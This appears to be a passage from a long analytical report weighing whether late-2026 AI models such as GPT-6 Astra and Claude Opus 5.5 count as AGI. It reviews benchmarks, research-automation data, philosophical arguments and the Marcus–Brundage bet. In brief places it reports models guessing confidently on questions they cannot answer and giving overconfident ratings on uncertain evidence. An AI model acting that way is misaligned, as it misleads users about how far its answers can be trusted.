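A researcher also has to choose which questions and experiments are worth the effort. METR tested this in its November update by asking models to design new AI evaluations for its own researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At evaluation design, models had improved from clearly below the bar a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" with Claude Opus 5.5. METR had too few tasks of this kind to estimate a trend.

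*TasteVal*, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, gives a more favourable picture. Claude Opus 5.5 worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research, designing experiments for a fixed coding agent to run and drawing conclusions from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and compared the model with the best human attempt on each problem. Opus 5.5 used computing power in its experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts did, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

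These findings are compatible. Calculating efficiency requires a measurable result, so *TasteVal* tests how well a model chooses experiments once somebody has set the problem. METR's task left more of the goal open, and people had to judge whether the outcome was useful to them.

People still supply most of the direction inside the companies. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). But one pretraining specialist said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another researcher thought he was better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

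Google DeepMind has reported that AI wrote most of its production code in October 2026, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The figure doesn't measure how much human effort each change took, so a one-line correction would count the same as a day of joint work.

Models can speed up research a great deal without doing it alone. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers told METR they use the models mainly as assistants. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the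 evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

### Driving and physical work

None of the tests above involves lifting, repairing or driving anything. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun replied that there were still no "level-5" self-driving cars, which could drive themselves anywhere and in any conditions a person could manage. He said that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without training.

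Readers fairly objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of experience of the world, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. Services such as Waymo's are good evidence that machines can do paid driving within the areas and conditions their operators have approved, but they use specialised systems, so they do not show that a language model can drive. LeCun's comparison with children is harder to answer, because household and building work is rarely done in the controlled conditions of a factory.

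How much physical work matters depends on the definition of AGI. The Levels of AGI framework explicitly leaves out physical tasks, and none of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues test includes manual skill. Mollick uses a definition limited to intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and notes that this leaves out most jobs, in which computer use is only one task among many. ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a human can acquire, which would include plumbing, although its games don't test it.

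The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter doesn't exclude physical work, such as building, cooking, nursing and driving, so even perfect scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would show that a model can do only part of the work the definition covers. Whether computer work alone could amount to "most" economically valuable work depends on whether one counts wages, hours or jobs, which the Charter doesn't specify.

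### Ability and adoption

How much companies use AI is a separate matter from what it can do. The Stanford economist Nick Bloom and his colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives, most of whom said AI had so far had little measurable effect on their firms. Upwork (2026), which quotes him, found that its freelancers who do AI work earn 34% more per hour than those who don't. The benefits were uneven, since the number of contracts for AI-assisted creative production grew by 90% in a year but earnings per contract fell by 13%.

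Upwork's data can't show that AI caused the higher pay, since skilled freelancers may be quicker to adopt it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI simply replaces freelancers, though both companies have a commercial interest in the subject.

Slow adoption could mean that firms are failing to use something that works. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* takes roughly this view, arguing that a record time horizon won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control. But checking has a cost, so caution can be reasonable. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c hours. If the person has to start again after a failure, the expected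 time with the agent is

c + (1 − p) × T

The agent saves time only if checking its work takes less time than its success rate multiplied by the time a person needs for the task. With OpenAI's success rate of 46% and a three-hour task, the limit on checking time is about 1 hour 23 minutes. If checking takes half an hour, the expected time falls from 3 hours to about 2 hours 7 minutes. If checking takes two hours, as it might for a legal opinion, the expected time rises to about 3 hours 37 minutes.

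The same agent can therefore be valuable in one office and useless in another. OpenAI's researchers, who can often check code quickly by running it, use agents heavily. The median researcher's use in October would have cost about $2,400 a day at the company's public prices. In a survey, the typical researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months to keep the agents, even though the agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

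People can also adopt a model quickly once it becomes reliable at a task. Epoch removed basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work.

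## Do today's models already count as AGI?

Some researchers think language models reached AGI well before GPT-6 Astra came out. Four academics made the best-known case for this in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before executives at OpenAI and Nvidia said AGI had arrived. Critics replied that high scores are not the same as general intelligence, though newer results have made some of their evidence outdated.

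### The argument in *Nature*

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, machine learning and linguistics, start from a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. According to Erika Johnson's article for the University of California, they require breadth across areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and strong performance in each. They do not require perfection, because even experts have gaps in their knowledge, or mastery of every subject, because no individual has it. They also do not require a human-like brain, a body or abilities beyond the human range.

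People infer that someone understands something from what that person says and does, without looking inside their head, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines in the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, calls this an inference to the best explanation. If somebody talks sensibly about many subjects and solves new problems in them, general intelligence explains this better than luck or memorised answers.

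Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers:

| Tier | What it requires | Their verdict on leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | basic literacy and adequate conversation | met |
| Expert | gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | met |
| Superhuman | revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | not needed, since few people achieve this |

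Evidence on the lowest tier includes a 2025 Turing test in which judges had to choose which of two conversation partners was human. They chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* treats this result as one piece of evidence among many, because researchers question how much the test shows about intelligence.

The tiers work less well for machines than for people. Someone who solves PhD-level problems in two fields can almost certainly remember what a colleague asked for yesterday, so nobody needs to test their memory. GPT-5 could solve such problems but scored zero on storing new memories. Chen and colleagues are right that people get credit for general intelligence on weaker evidence than there is for models, but that is because everyone already knows what else a typical person can do.

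### Five objections they answer

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections, including that models do not set their own goals. They accept that a model usually acts only when a user gives it a task, but compare it to the Oracle of Delphi, which they say would count as intelligent if it answered every question accurately, even if it never spoke first. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thinks they dismiss the objection too quickly. He thinks general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively.

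Conner's objection applies more to a chatbot than to an agent. An agent repairing a program sets its own intermediate goals, such as finding out why a test failed, and a developer can easily schedule it to start without a user. But people still supply the larger purpose. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that even in the research breakthroughs of November 2026, humans set the agenda and provided the initial strategies. The comparison with the oracle also fails under OpenAI's Charter, which requires AGI to be "highly autonomous".

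Another objection is that intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. They see the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. But as Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous, their own definition refers to the tasks that humans can do, and some of those involve controlling a body. Hawking also learned about the world as a child who could move around in it, so his case does not show that intelligence can develop without movement.

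The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised a related doubt in a 2024 essay in *Science*. She wrote that people who study biological intelligence are sceptical that "cognitive" ability can be separated from physical and social life, because human thinking draws on bodily and emotional experience and on learning from other people. This is a good reason to look for gaps in systems that learned mostly from text, such as misjudging what a client would dislike. But we can't use it to predict where every gap will be. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for theory of mind, a social ability.

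Critics also say that models lack a world model. Chen and colleagues say that having one requires only the ability to answer questions about what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan objects on Daily Nous that this conflicts with John Searle's "Chinese room" argument, which Chen and colleagues do not address. Searle imagined somebody who uses a rule book to write sensible replies to Chinese messages without understanding any Chinese.

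Whether or not Searle is right, asking a model about changed circumstances is a useful practical test. The model trained on New York taxi routes gave good directions until it had to handle detours, which revealed that its map was wrong. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) credited Astra with creating and using symbolic world models in the ARC-AGI-3 games. He had campaigned for such models for nearly a decade and called the result "extraordinarily" vindicating. But he thought the key question was how robust the ability is, which cannot be judged from success in small games.

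Chen and colleagues answer the objection about hallucinations by arguing that people also have false memories and state them confidently. A commenter on Daily Nous replies that a philosophy professor can usually say where their knowledge runs out, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. This objection is stronger because it concerns recognizing the limits of one's knowledge rather than being wrong, but it no longer applies equally to all models. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Argon rarely guessed on questions it could not answer correctly, while GPT-6.2 Astra often did.

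Chen and colleagues' answer about learning is their least satisfactory. To the objection that models need far more data than children, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but if both players took up a new game, the faster learner would probably be better at it within a month, and general intelligence is supposed to help with new things. Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 are a more convincing answer, because it needed fewer moves than a typical successful person to learn most levels. The objection now applies more clearly to pretraining than to how a model learns an unfamiliar game.

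### Behaviour and mechanism

Maudlin accepts that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in a person, but denies that output alone can establish it in a machine. He imagines an enormous table that contains a suitable reply to every possible message. A program that only looked up replies in this table could pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* notes that the philosopher Ned Block made this kind of argument long before language models.

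A table like that could not exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible messages of just 20 tokens is

50,000^20 ≈ 10^94

A table storing a reply to every possible prompt would not fit in the observable universe, which contains only about 10^80 atoms. A language model has to fit on real computers, so it must calculate most of its answers. Maudlin considers the table's size irrelevant because the table proves that good output does not guarantee intelligence. He is right as a point of logic, but Chen and colleagues only need intelligence to be the best explanation of the models' output, and a table too large to exist is not a plausible alternative.

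Maudlin has a better argument about background knowledge. Shoppers can normally tell at a glance that fruit is real, but they should look more closely if they know that people have spent years making convincing imitations. Developers trained language models on human writing, so human-sounding text is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person. This is a reason to test models on unfamiliar problems, but not to disregard the results when they pass.

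In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that only the human mind is a black box. People built language models and know that they work by statistical prediction, which in Vannacci's view is enough to explain what the models do without appealing to understanding. For Vannacci, AGI would require behaviour that statistical prediction cannot fully explain.

This confuses what training rewards with what the trained network calculates. Natural selection explains why people have brains, but not how somebody solves an equation. Similarly, researchers had to run experiments to discover that a model trained on Othello moves keeps a record of the board, because nobody could have worked that out from the rule "predict the next token". If neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour in terms of neurons, people would also fail Vannacci's standard. He could reply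 that the word "intelligence" gets its meaning from people, but that is a claim about language, which no discovery about models could refute.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* separates these positions using a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr. One can describe a system by the problem it solves, by the steps and representations it uses, or by the physical parts that carry them out. For example, two pupils can solve 7 × 8 in different ways, one by remembering the answer and the other by adding eights. Chen and colleagues care mainly about which problems a system can solve, while Maudlin thinks it must also solve them in roughly the way people do.

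### The reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their response in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that success on a fixed set of tests was never enough to qualify.

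History supports only part of this. Pennachin and Goertzel did expect an AGI to learn and to improve at new types of problem. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also treat economic definitions as a later reinterpretation, but Gubrud, who used the phrase first, was already asking in 1997 whether machines could replace people in industrial and military work.

Their criticism of benchmarks is stronger. Developers can train models on test questions or close imitations, and the models may then do worse when conditions change slightly. They cite Gu and colleagues (2025), who found that medical models stayed accurate even when important information was missing. If a model still chooses the right diagnosis after researchers remove the scan, it is probably relying on clues in the question, and its score doesn't show that it would be safe with real patients.

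They also argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including photographs they had never seen. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. Their main modern example is a study by Loru, Nudo and colleagues, including Quattrociocchi (2025), in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but people and models used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, whereas the models tended to give confident ratings even when the material described the evidence as uncertain.

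This is good evidence that matching ratings can hide an important difference. But the researchers found the difference by looking at more behaviour, since expressing confidence and declining to answer are both behaviours. The study therefore supports improving behavioural tests more than abandoning them. It is also from 2025, and overconfidence can change from one model to the next.

The economic evidence is weaker still. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms had seen meaningful returns. These figures also depend on habits, the time it takes to check a model's work, and costs, which could make a system too expensive to use even if it matched people at every mental task.

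### Which of their claims still hold?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted the mathematical proofs that models had produced by early 2026 as solutions to isolated problems, some of which had stayed open mainly because few people had worked on them. Models' results no longer fit that description. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #189*, OpenAI released solutions in October to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using about three hours of computing per question on average. Neglect also cannot explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

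They also said that such proofs came from quickly searching and recombining known techniques, which is harder to assess. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem, after which it "far outpaced" him. The proof builds on a method that Stepanov had used on a related problem. That method depends on multiplicity (roughly, how many times the same root occurs), which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. The ideas from the simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to try a chain of operations that each imitate multiplicity, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge expected that suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

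Making an old method work where nobody knew how to apply it is a kind of recombination, but human mathematicians do much the same. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) uses irony to make fun of the idea that language models only repeat patterns.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof amazing but denies that it shows AGI, arguing that AGI would not have needed a gifted mathematician to guide the work for months. This sets the bar too high, because a system can need help with the hardest problem in a field and still be at human level. Almost every person would need far more help. The guidance does show that Claude was not working as an independent researcher.

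Some of Marcus's other points are stronger. In *Two critical updates re*, he draws on a lecture by Terence Tao to distinguish solving open problems from building new theories, and says he saw no evidence of Astra building new theories. He also complained that OpenAI had reported its successes without its failures. Going by the October release, the model failed at roughly 82% of the 500 problems if it tried them all. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus calls it a fallacy of composition to infer general brilliance from brilliance at mathematics. Computers can check proofs and generate endless practice problems in mathematics, but they cannot do the same for military strategy.

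Models still struggle with long tasks, but they can now complete some of them. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. By METR's measure, the best models can now complete software tasks that take a person about a week, though only half the time.

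Models can attempt much longer jobs than before, but their reliability has not caught up. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reported in September that Astra could work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only 70 minutes at 80%. METR later estimated a much higher figure for the 50% rate. In Huxiu's figures, the longer time is about 10 times the shorter one, compared with about 11 times for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. The gap between how long a job models can sometimes complete and how long a job they can usually complete has therefore hardly narrowed in proportion.

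Huxiu also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave carelessly and lost $62,000 in its first four months. New human shopkeepers lose money too, so one shop is weak evidence, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues' doubts still look reasonable for this kind of open-ended work.

### GPT-6 Astra and earlier tests of AGI

A week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society, which runs the main academic conference on AGI, assessed the model against tests that researchers had proposed. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) found no generally accepted test, and found that nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the abilities the proposals cover. For the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, it relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. The table lists some of the proposals with the closest results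 available by December 2026.

| Test | What a system has to do | Closest result |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | pass for human in written conversation | GPT-4.5 passed; no direct result for Astra |
| Lovelace Test | create something its designers cannot explain from its design | evidence from earlier GPT models only |
| Psychological test battery | match people across mental abilities | GPT-5 scored 57%; no full score for Astra |
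| ARC-AGI-3 | learn unfamiliar games without instructions | Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Nilsson's employment test | do the jobs that people are paid to do | not run in full; Claude Fable 5 matched professionals on about 16% of freelance projects |
| Wozniak's coffee test | make coffee in an unfamiliar home | requires a robot; not run on Astra |
| Robot Student Test | take university courses and earn a degree as a student would | not run on Astra |

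The Lovelace Test was meant to detect originality, but it suits language models badly. A neural network's designers can rarely explain any particular output in detail, so even a dull sentence might pass. The employment test is closest to OpenAI's definition of AGI, and the available evidence suggests that models would fail it.

AGI Society also objects to crediting one model with another's achievements. An internal model stronger than Astra found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra then helped put it into a form that a computer could check. A company's models may together have abilities that none of them has alone, but most definitions of AGI concern a single system.

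Astra's scores are uneven. It got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. Live Science reports that independent researchers attribute its record results to heavy prompt optimisation. That explanation fits the ARC-AGI-3 result poorly, because the adapter preserved Astra's memory and contained no advice about the games. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society (ACS, 2026) that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

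### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, tried to make the question concrete with a bet. In December 2024, Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000. In an ordinary bet, where the loser pays the winner, those odds would be fair only if Brundage had about a 91% chance of winning.

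They describe four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as close to the limit of human ability. The list appears to follow that order.

| | Task | Human level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and characters | ordinary adult |
| 2 | Do the same with a new novel, going beyond the literal text | ordinary adult |
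| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | ordinary adult |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | ordinary adult |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | expert |
| 6 | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description | expert |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-quality books with little or no human help | exceptional |
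| 8 | Write Oscar-quality screenplays with little or no human help | exceptional |
| 9 | Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries with little or no human help | exceptional |
| 10 | Turn mathematical proofs written for people into a form a computer can check | exceptional |

A panel of judges will decide the result. A single system may be adjusted for different tasks, but ten separate systems would not count. Each task has to be possible at a reasonable cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result would not depend on advances in robotics.

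The panel has not ruled yet, so no score is official. On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. A few days later he said that Astra met one or two, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). His change of assessment within a week shows how much unofficial scores depend on judgement.

The evidence is strongest for task 10, since models have already put very long proofs into checkable form. Under a standard suggested in later discussion of the bet, a model would have to succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. A model with a 0.95 probability of success on each paper would pass only 0.95^20, or about 36%, of the time. ARC-AGI-3 is encouraging for task 4, but its games are small and turn-based, while the task covers "almost any new video game", including large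 ones that need quick reactions. The Riemann proof would not count for task 9, because Alpöge contributed too much.

Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, describes the tasks on Marcus and Brundage's list as things a well-educated adult can do. Marcus and Brundage do not say this, and it is plainly wrong for writing Oscar-quality screenplays. A system that could do all the ordinary and expert tasks would score six, and would need two of the exceptional ones to reach eight. Marcus and Brundage reasonably call a score of eight strong evidence of generality, but a lower score would not show that a system falls short of human level.

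Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that several of the tasks on Marcus's list look more like tests of superintelligence, and that critics keep changing the standard for AGI. It is right about the difficulty of the tasks. But the list dates from December 2024, long before Astra, so Marcus did not write it in response to the model's success.

The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that models have "absolutely" not achieved AGI by this list. When he asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, it finished the job, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Most adults who use a computer could do this task alone, so it is a fairer comparison with human ability than winning an Oscar.

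### Elon Musk and Yann LeCun

In November 2026 Musk said the proof of the Riemann hypothesis marked the arrival of superintelligence and of the "Singularity", a point after which AI progress would become too fast to predict. LeCun answered with his examples of driving and children's physical skills, and added that Musk already had billions of hours of driving data for training, NDTV reports.

One of LeCun's critics compared him to people who once mocked ChatGPT for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". The critic had a point, since developers often fix failures that looked fundamental. But LeCun was disputing a claim about today's models, so their current failures still count, even if developers may fix them by next year.

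Musk's inference was weaker than LeCun's, because a single proof produced with a mathematician's help cannot establish superhuman ability across a wide range of tasks. LeCun's examples count against Musk's claim, but they do not show that models fall short of AGI under definitions that exclude physical work. Chen and colleagues do not require superhuman ability or a body for AGI, so neither man was testing their claim.

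### Which disagreements are about facts?

A simple test is to ban the words "intelligence" and "AGI" and see whether the two sides still expect different things to happen. Marcus and an enthusiast might give very different odds that Astra could run a shop for a year without help, a factual disagreement that someone could settle by trying it. Chen and Maudlin could agree about everything a model will ever do and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, so no experiment on its behaviour would settle their dispute.

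| Question | Type of disagreement | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do models stay reliable when conditions change? | fact | new private tests that vary familiar problems |
| Can they build mathematical theories as well as prove theorems? | mostly fact | years of use by mathematicians |
| Do high scores come from practice on similar tests? | fact | access to training data |
| Must AGI include physical skill? | word | a choice of definition |
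| Must a machine think in a human-like way? | word | a choice of definition |
| Must AGI set its own goals? | both | a definition, then long trials without supervision |
| Does it have to learn as efficiently as a person? | both | a definition, then a decision about whether pretraining counts |

In *Turing cycles* (2026), the philosopher P. D. Magnus objects to the question Chen and colleagues ask. He describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of related abilities, so the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another. He is right that the term has more than one sense, but that does not make every answer equally good. Those who answer yes because models can discuss almost any subject at an expert level have a true reason, as do those who answer no because models cannot yet do most jobs unsupervised.

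Shane Legg, who suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, does not use it the way Chen and colleagues do. In late November 2026, he raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. He did so because that month's results impressed him, but he still put AGI in the future.
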